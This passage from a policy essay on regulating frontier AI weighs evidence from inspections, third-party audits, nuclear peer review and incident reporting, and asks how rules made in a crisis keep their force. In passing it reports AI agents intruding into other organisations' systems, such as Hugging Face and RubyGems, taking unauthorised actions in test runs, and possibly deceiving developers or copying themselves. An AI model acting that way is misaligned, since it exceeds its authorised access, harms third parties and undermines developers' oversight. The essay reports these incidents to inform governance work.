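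A government can protect a company out of national pride, even if its military does not need the company. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France hoped that the start-up Mistral would become a European rival to the American developers. The final act kept binding rules but reserved the stricter ones for the most powerful models. Mistral could not have vetoed the act, but the French government had real influence over its terms.

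### Foreign developers and downloadable models

An order also works only if the company can carry it out. Anthropic could switch off its models in June because they ran on computers it controlled, but neither a developer nor a court can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

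After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can still order websites to remove copies, forbid cloud companies to run the model, or ban contractors from using it. These measures work on law-abiding businesses, which account for most use, but not on a criminal with a saved copy and enough computing power. A rule about dangerous open models therefore has to apply before the weights are published. If a government waits for a shock, the model responsible may already be on thousands of computers.

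Only the developer's own government can easily impose a rule on a foreign model before its release. The United States can make training more expensive for Chinese developers by restricting chips, and it can keep their products out of American government systems, but it cannot send an inspector to DeepSeek's offices without China's consent. Governing a foreign company therefore depends on agreement with its government, and the argument about treaty depth applies again. China and the United States would probably both comply with a treaty that only required them to report serious AI accidents, as governments did after Chernobyl. A treaty that limited training would need inspectors in both countries' data centres, and neither country can impose them on the other as a victor could on a defeated state.

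## What makes imposed rules change a company's behaviour

Officials have more ways to punish a company than to punish a foreign government, but a company can avoid every punishment without becoming any safer. Compliance means doing what a rule requires, while effectiveness is how much the rule reduces the danger lawmakers meant it to address.

A developer could comply fully with SB 53 while the chance of a serious escape from its test environments rises with each new model. It could publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each model, and tell the state about every critical safety incident on time. Over two years, its models could become much better at hacking while it kept testing them in the same closed environments. That would still comply with its framework if the framework promised only a yearly review of those environments and the developer carried it out.

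Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to file yearly pollution audits. Auditors reported that 7% of the factories in one sample exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The regulator therefore learned very little about the factories' pollution from the audits they filed.

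*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from the experience of nuclear power that AI rules should reward "genuine engagement with emerging risks" over superficial adherence to set procedures. The aim is sensible, but an official can check whether a company followed a procedure much more easily than whether it engaged with a risk. Economists have run a few good tests of what makes companies reduce a danger rather than just document it, nearly all of them in ordinary workplaces and factories.

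### Random workplace inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so an inspection can get credit for an improvement that would have happened without it.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which unintentionally created a good test of whether inspections work. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The study found no sign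 that inspections reduced jobs or sales, and slightly fewer of the inspected firms went out of business (4.4%, against 5.6%).

The three economists counted compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for regulators. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. Levine (2012) gave an example in testimony to a House subcommittee. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after federal officials fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

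The study was not a true randomised trial because the economists did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample and had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate in its review.

The same three researchers later did a larger trial without this weakness. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used lotteries to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so the estimated effect of an actual inspection was larger, a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection.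 The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the agency prevented each serious injury for about $4,250.

The two studies covered different firms and different kinds of injury, so they do not contradict each other. But the larger and better-designed study found an effect less than half as big, which suggests that 9.4% is at the high end of the range. Neither study measured how much the fear of inspection improves workplaces that inspectors never visit.

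Inspections raise the probability, in Becker's condition, that a company will be penalised for breaking a rule. OSHA has about 2,000 inspectors for millions of workplaces, so that probability is low for most employers. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, so a government could afford to keep inspectors at all of them permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear plants. Asianet Newsable reported that Governor Newsom, in his September order, asked California's agencies to consider a similar arrangement, with independent auditors stationed inside the largest laboratories.

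### Publicity about violations

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it fined a workplace more than a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson then looked at other nearby employers in the same industry.

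After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other employers within about five kilometres. A typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), so nearby employers seem to have reacted more strongly to a neighbour's bad publicity than they would have to an inspection of their own. The effect of the publicity weakened with distance but was still present at 50 kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

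OSHA's former director said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Losing customers may have been one reason, since Starbucks stopped buying from one flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. But workers may have mattered more than customers. Employers improved a great deal where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak, perhaps because organised workers could use the bad publicity in bargaining. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reported that the effects were also larger in places with healthy local newspapers.

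The method measures the effect of publicising fines of around $40,000, which might differ from the effect of publicising a disaster. Johnson could see an employer's violations only if OSHA inspected it, and a press release might change which employers OSHA inspects. He sets out this problem formally in the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*.

The figure of 210 inspections almost certainly does not apply to AI. The figure is high because one press release reached many employers who had barely thought about OSHA. Frontier developers are few, watch each other closely, and already make national news when they fail.

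The finding about workers is more relevant. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but their skills are scarce and a competitor would quickly hire many of them. A developer that lost its best researchers after a scandal would probably suffer more than one that paid a $1 million fine. Researchers may not use this power, though, since many own shares that gain value when their company moves faster.

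### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's High Court created the state's environmental audit system in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so evidently many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

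Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Of 473 factories, they randomly moved 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- Researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
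- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors who reported accurately earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a factory's emissions as below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below it, where they would attract little notice. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one.

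In response, the factories cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or an estimated 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most at risk of severe punishment.

This is the most useful of the experiments for AI policy, because it measured how a change in the auditors' incentives affected the danger itself. However, Duflo and her colleagues introduced the four features together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little if nobody checks their work. The regulator also had power over the factories, and in the year before the experiment it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them. Honest reports to a regulator without such powers might have changed nothing.

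Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. The evaluation organisation 3ie attributes this partly to unusual local conditions, including court supervision and broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system did not work.

### Peer pressure among nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 because another accident like Three Mile Island, at any company's plant, could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. He also thought the utilities wanted to escape tougher federal regulation.

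The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the 2010 spill, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. Most of the team were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility under inspection. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

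The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could read the grades at INPO's office and charged safer sites less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave.

Much of INPO's reputation comes from what happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including operators asleep at work, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to fix them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

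People in the industry tend to give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and candid private reviews rather than to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with a nuclear station in Michigan, said he always knew what was going on at his reactors but was less sure about his coal plants. His account is good evidence that INPO gets executives' attention. But at Peach Bottom, more than two years of INPO's criticism did not bring enough change until the regulator closed the plant.

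Nuclear plants became safer over INPO's first three decades. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer and workers' exposure to radiation fell. It is unclear how much INPO contributed, because every American plant belonged to it and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. There was also at least one bad failure. In 2002, after INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining.

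The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1985, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme relied on peer pressure. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Membership was not random, so the programme may not have caused the difference. But in those years it had no outside inspections or serious penalties to stop a company from joining for the publicity alone.

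Rees reported that INPO also kept its grades secret, which fits awkwardly with Johnson's findings. A review commissioned by the industry in the 1980s recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused, arguing that staff would speak less freely to inspectors if the results were public. Secrecy probably does less harm in a group where the executives, the insurer and the regulator all learn about serious problems than in an industry where nobody outside the company does.

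The oil industry has more in common with AI than nuclear power does. Rex Tillerson, then the head of ExxonMobil, told the Deepwater Horizon commission that his industry was always moving to new places and new technologies. Oil companies also kept secrets from competitors and worried about antitrust law. The commission still recommended a safety institute, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. In 2011, the lobby group set up a safety institute within its own organisation. Five years later, the federal Chemical Safety Board found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf of Mexico, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2016).

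The closest equivalent in AI to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, but unlike INPO it does not grade its members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls it a possible "germ" of such an institution, but still very far from being one. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they did not lose customers by helping one another. OpenAI competes with Google, so it would be much more reluctant to let Google's engineers spend two weeks examining how it trains and tests its models.

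Insurance might help replace some of this missing solidarity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could raise developers' profits if it prevented an accident that would have destroyed public trust in AI. But an insurer needs some idea of how likely an accident is before it can charge a careless developer more. Nuclear insurers had INPO's grades to help them judge this.

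### Audits of AI developers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations, private bodies that test whether an AI developer meets safety standards (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. It bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it, and from taking on an audit if they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement.

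Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as a "voluntary flexible framework". In its analysis of an early version of AB 1405, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the register would be ready if a later law required audits. According to the California State Assembly, the legislature had considered requiring audits from 2030 in SB 53 but dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Even the voluntary system will take time to set up. Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and to finish most of the work on the register by December 2027.

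AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest are worthwhile, but they resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. Auditors there could not keep the same client indefinitely and could lose their certificates for lying, but they still depended on pleasing the clients who paid them. California's laws also let developers pick their own auditors.

Rif Saurous of METR, one of the few organisations that audit AI companies, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", which might otherwise stop working with them. A nonprofit such as METR also needs developers' help to do its work. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators used the credits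 to run a model from the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack.

METR's findings may still be right. Its count of the agents involved was embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests that the pressure has limits, and Saurous's testimony is one employee's impression. Nobody has compared evaluators' reports with independent checks, as researchers did in Gujarat, so the size of any bias is unknown.

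The recommendations Newsom released in November would change more of the auditors' incentives. According to CalMatters, the state would license verification organizations and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or competent enough. The experts also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations itself, so developers would no longer choose their own auditors. Random Lengths News reports that testing would be required during a model's training and development as well as after its release.

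| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | California's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | Possibly the state |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
| Main check on the auditor | Requalification every two years | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | A licence that the state can revoke |

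California's plan would be stronger if a second team repeated a sample of the tests, which the state could fund from the same surcharge. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can test a frontier model and those that can are specialised. An expert in biological weapons may be the wrong person to judge whether a model can escape from a closed network, so the state could choose at random among the qualified specialists for each kind of test.

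The federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to reviews by independent verification organizations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside audits. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophe would give an evaluator a good reason to refuse a client who asked it to wait. But the bill would supersede the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so weak federal audits could replace stronger state ones.

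Even an honest auditor can only check a company against a standard. If the developer wrote the standard, as under Illinois's law, a good audit shows that the developer complied but little about whether the model is safe. California's recommendations would have the state set minimum standards instead, which would be unusual internationally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 countries without a frontier developer, and finds that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that test AI in these jurisdictions can act on what they find.

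### Incident reporting

Inspectors, newspapers, auditors and insurers can respond to a failure only if they hear about it. In the summer of 2026, outsiders often found AI failures before the developer did, as happened with OpenAI's agents on RubyGems.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint against it. They were far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and none is known to have hurt anyone. The law counts a company's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It has a separate category of incident for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely.

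The EU's reporting duty is broader, but its scope is open to dispute. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A developer could argue that an unreleased model in an internal test is not yet a system on the European market, and that breaking into another company's computers does not necessarily cause serious harm to property. The Commission could reply that the duty applies to the model itself, including during development. The EU's code of practice supports the broader view because it includes a commitment to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the code is voluntary, so it does not settle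 the question for developers that have not signed it.

Schwab and colleagues note that neither law requires companies to report near misses. This is a serious gap because near misses are much more common than disasters. In ten test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from a public database to estimate how often companies report failures. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found 95% of the incidents first. Of the cases where the EU's rules on serious incidents would apply, 82.9% contained no evidence of a formal report.

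These numbers overstate the problem. Failures that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely get into a public database, and a company may have filed a report that no journalist mentioned. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU's rules existed. Mumtaz and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which 87.5% of incidents discovered by the company itself at least partly met the EU's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But they judged monitoring partly by how each incident was discovered, so a large gap was almost inevitable. The first group also had only 24 incidents. The study is better evidence that the public depends on outsiders for news of AI failures than that internal monitoring makes companies comply.

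California's proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents could matter in cases like Hugging Face's. A week passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission. Under the present 15-day limit, a developer in OpenAI's position could stay silent for that week even if it had known from the start. A victim that learned within two days whose agents were in its network could ask the developer to stop them and hand over its records.

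Reports made to a short deadline are often wrong or incomplete. European data protection law deals with this by requiring companies to report a data breach within 72 hours, where feasible, and letting them supply the details later. An AI law could similarly require a few lines within 48 hours and a full account after several weeks.

A shorter deadline would still achieve little by itself. It would not help if the developer had failed to notice what its agents were doing, as with RubyGems, or if the incident fell outside the definition. Newsom's September order asked for advice on expanding the definition to include more kinds of loss of control, which would probably produce more useful reports than the new deadline. If so, the number of recorded incidents will jump, as recorded injuries did after OSHA's fines in the 1980s, but the jump alone would not show that AI had become more dangerous.

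Companies also need a reason to report failures that nobody else would discover. As OpenAI has found, a candid disclosure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. INPO similarly removes a plant's name before sharing the lessons of an incident with other utilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to adapt such systems to AI accidents and near misses. Such protection suits minor failures, but it would be hard to defend for an attack that harmed another company, whose owners have a right to know who was responsible.

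### Fast-changing systems and rare disasters

California's inspections may have had such lasting effects because a factory that installs a guard on a dangerous saw will probably still have it five years later. But frontier AI developers release new models every few months, and a test of one model may reveal little about the next. INPO's reviews took five or six weeks and happened every two years. An auditor on that schedule would miss several generations of models between visits.

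The staff who design closed test environments, the software that monitors agents and the rule about who can stop a test may all outlast a particular AI model. Auditors can examine these even if they cannot keep up with every release. The law can also delay a release until auditors have examined it. In aviation, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the regulator has certified it. Since the 1950s, airlines have moved from propellers to jets and from control cables to computers, while the accident rate has fallen enormously.

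The rarity of catastrophes is a harder problem. The workplaces in the federal inspection trial averaged about 20 serious injuries each over four years, so researchers could hope to detect a drop of a few per cent. Nobody can measure an AI law's effect on catastrophes that way. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new law would cut this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the law and 78% with it, so a quiet decade would be only slight evidence that the law had worked.

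Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to accidents about every three years. After the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963, which killed 129 people, it introduced SUBSAFE, a system for checking that a submarine would stay watertight and could recover from flooding. Officers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that everyone has followed the rules. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Changes in the rate of rare disasters are hard to show, but the earlier losses were frequent enough to show this one. Better technology surely helped, and the Navy was governing itself, so this is weak evidence about rules that a government imposes on a company. But it suggests that strictly and permanently separating the people who want to launch something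 from the people who decide whether it is safe can prevent very large accidents.

For AI, officials will have to judge a rule mainly by its effect on smaller failures. Nineteen unauthorised actions in ten test runs are frequent enough to count. If a government required better containment, it could repeat the tests afterwards and see whether the number fell. It could also apply the requirement to a random half of a developer's test environments first, which would provide the comparison group that most of the history of nuclear safety lacks.

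Companies can become good at preventing the failures that officials count while neglecting others. BP had reduced its rate of injuries and illnesses by 75% in the decade before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, largely by addressing hazards such as falls. Those improvements did little to prevent a blowout, because preventing one depends on how engineers design and test the well. An AI developer could likewise stop its agents from wandering into other companies' websites and remain unprepared for a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Regulators would need to test for that kind of failure directly, and change the tests often enough that developers could not prepare only for the previous test.

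## Why imposed rules weaken over time

A developer that contains its models carefully during inspections may grow careless once the inspections stop. A regime is durable if it keeps its force after attention fades and governments change. Durability is separate from effectiveness, since a rule can last for decades without being useful, and even a useful rule can disappear within a year.

Rules can lose their force in five ways:

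- Repeal: the legislature abolishes the rule, in whole or in part.
- Delay: officials postpone the rule, or never write the detailed regulations it depends on.
- Underfunding: the agency keeps its powers but cannot afford the staff to use them.
- Weak enforcement: the agency has staff, but they seldom investigate or penalise anyone.
- Poor fit: the technology changes and the rule does not. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, for example, some dangerous models would fall below the threshold in the state laws on frontier AI.

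Rules can weaken through delay and neglect, which need no vote and get little news coverage. Repeal, by contrast, usually takes a public vote, which gives a rule's supporters a chance to fight for it.

### How attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, but people are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things as they are. Some get discouraged and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually competing for attention. For a long time afterward, the problem attracts only occasional interest.

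Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that these tend to hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack drama or lose it. The AI intrusions of 2026 mostly fit, because they directly harmed a few organisations while many people use the developers' products. But new models come out every few months, and each could cause a new incident. Attention to AI might therefore last longer than attention to a single oil spill, unless people get used to the incidents.

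Downs expected the institutions that a government creates at the peak of public attention to outlast that attention. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty, but Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Some of the office's programmes lasted much longer, including Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children.

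*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. This suggests that a problem seldom returns to complete neglect. It does not prove that programmes stayed strong, because abolishing an agency also counts as activity and the whole government was growing.

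### Concentrated interests and capture

Companies stay interested in the rules that bind them. Suppose a safety rule costs each of five developers $200 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The public gains $3 billion a year, three times what the developers lose. But each developer can afford full-time lobbyists, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to protect $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

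Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads a regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies can bribe officials, but officials may also depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the federal Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore drilling and enforced its safety rules. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one of the agency's Louisiana offices had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

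An AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture even if its staff were honest. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and most people qualified to inspect those models have worked for a developer or could earn much more by joining one.

Lenient rules do not prove capture, because regulators may sincerely favor them. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares the regulation of American banks and asset managers from 2008 to 2018. He attributes differences in strictness to regulators' ideas about the purpose of financial regulation, interacting with concerns about reputation. An official who has always believed that strict rules hold back useful technology may make the same decision as a captured one. The remedies differ, because a ban on moving to industry jobs would not change a sincere belief.

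### Why some reforms gain defenders

The political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied why some reforms survive this pressure. According to Brown University's summary, his book *Reforms at Risk* argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and create new ones. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer call a policy's effect on later politics "policy feedback".

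Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, was running within a year of its passage in 1965. Its beneficiaries knew what they had gained and defended it. Model Cities, another 1960s programme, was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding, so no city gained enough to care when the programme ended.

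A reform can also survive by changing the industry. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it set a date for abolishing the agency that had protected them from competition. Airlines that could not adapt merged or went out of business, and the rest reorganised at great expense. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress wrote tax bills, and the loopholes came back.

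These cases illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it, because Patashnik and Zelizer chose them knowing how they turned out. The two also cite statistical work by other scholars, which found that laws passed over more opposition are more likely to be targeted for later amendment, and that spending programmes are more likely to end when a later Congress has a different partisan make-up from the one that created them.

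An AI safety rule is harder to defend than Medicare was, because nobody can point to the catastrophe it spared them. Its most reliable defenders may be developers that already comply and people who earn money from it, such as auditors. Auditors would help keep the rule in place, but they would have more reason to defend the number of audits than their quality.

### Should laws made in a crisis expire?

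*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a prominent group of scholars who consider laws passed in a financial crisis to be ill-conceived "bubble laws". The Yale law professor Roberta Romano is a leading member of this group. Her argument, which *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* states most compactly, has four premises:

1. Congress passes major financial laws in response to crises.
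2. Little information is available at that point, so legislators adopt ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly.
3. Financial markets keep changing in ways nobody can predict, so mistakes are inevitable.
4. The American system makes laws hard to revise or repeal, so the mistakes last.

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano concludes that such laws should contain a sunset clause that ends them after perhaps five or six years unless Congress renews them. She thinks the clause also needs criteria for judging the law, a review by independent experts, and a timetable that forces a vote on the experts' recommendations.

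Few people dispute that crises prompt most major financial laws. The claim that these laws draw on ready-made proposals is also well supported, but a proposal is not bad just because it is old. The 1962 drug law that followed the thalidomide scandal was largely ready-made, and its best-known requirement is still in force. Romano's account of the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, suggests that haste is not the main problem. Experts negotiated the second accord over about six years, without a crisis in their own banks, but she believes the accords contributed to the crash of 2008 by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same risky mortgage assets.

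The Basel example better supports her premise about change, which applies to AI more strongly than the other three. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013) similarly attributes the cycle of regulation and retreat to Congress's reliance on fixed rules in a changing economy. Romano and Levin later drew on evolutionary biology to restate the case for giving rules expiry dates in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*.

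John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also starts from the observation that crises produce financial laws, but he thinks the real danger comes later. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Investors are numerous, scattered and poorly organised, while financial companies are organised and well funded.
2. Only a crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the investors' side.
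3. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its advantage, and regulators write weak rules and enforce them timidly.
4. Congress and regulators correct most of the law's real flaws soon enough without a sunset clause.

If he is right, a sunset clause puts the decisive vote at a time when the industry is still paying attention but the public no longer is.

Romano disputes Coffee's picture of the two sides. Labour unions, public pension funds and the lawyers who sue companies are organised, well funded and active between crises. Businesses also disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over accounting rules. This objection is strong for many issues but weaker for rules against rare disasters. Coffee calls the prevention of financial collapse a "political orphan", because even investors' usual representatives may oppose limits on lending that eliminate jobs. AI safety could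 have the same problem if unions and pension funds came to depend on AI companies' growth.

She also accuses him of inconsistency for claiming both that the industry dominates the process and that the process is good at correcting a law's flaws. The two claims are compatible, because companies lobby against whatever costs them money, which will include both badly designed provisions and useful ones.

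Coffee's historical evidence also has a weak point. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces the cycle back to the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted the creation of companies, and presents the act as an angry Parliament's response to the South Sea crash. But Parliament passed the act in June, before the crash, and Coffee himself notes that the South Sea Company supported it to eliminate competitors.

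Romano's best evidence for sunset clauses comes from the 35 state legislatures that adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. But many of the agencies licensed professions whose members wanted licensing to continue, so reviewing them was not much like reviewing a safety rule that a powerful industry opposes.

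Two other federal laws are closer to what Coffee fears. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, but Congress let it expire. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which makes the government share insurers' losses from a terrorist attack, was also meant to be temporary. Insurers and property developers benefit from it, and Congress has renewed it four times. These cases fit the idea that sunset clauses favour laws with organised beneficiaries, though two cases cannot settle the dispute.

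Without a sunset clause, a law's opponents need the House, the Senate and usually the president to repeal it. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who need the same approval to keep it from expiring.

### Three regimes after their crises

Both theories predict that rules made after a shock will come under pressure, but Romano expects mistakes to persist and Coffee expects the rules to erode. Three American regimes offer a partial test.

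| Regime | Shock | Adopted | Main loosening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Accounting frauds, 2001–02 | July 2002 | 2007, 2010 and 2012 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Financial crisis, 2008 | July 2010 | May 2018 |
| Offshore well control rule | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | April 2016 | May 2019, partly reversed in August 2023 |

After the frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The most controversial provision, section 404(b), requires an outside auditor to report on a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law, and Romano complains that nobody considered whether it would suit public companies of every size.

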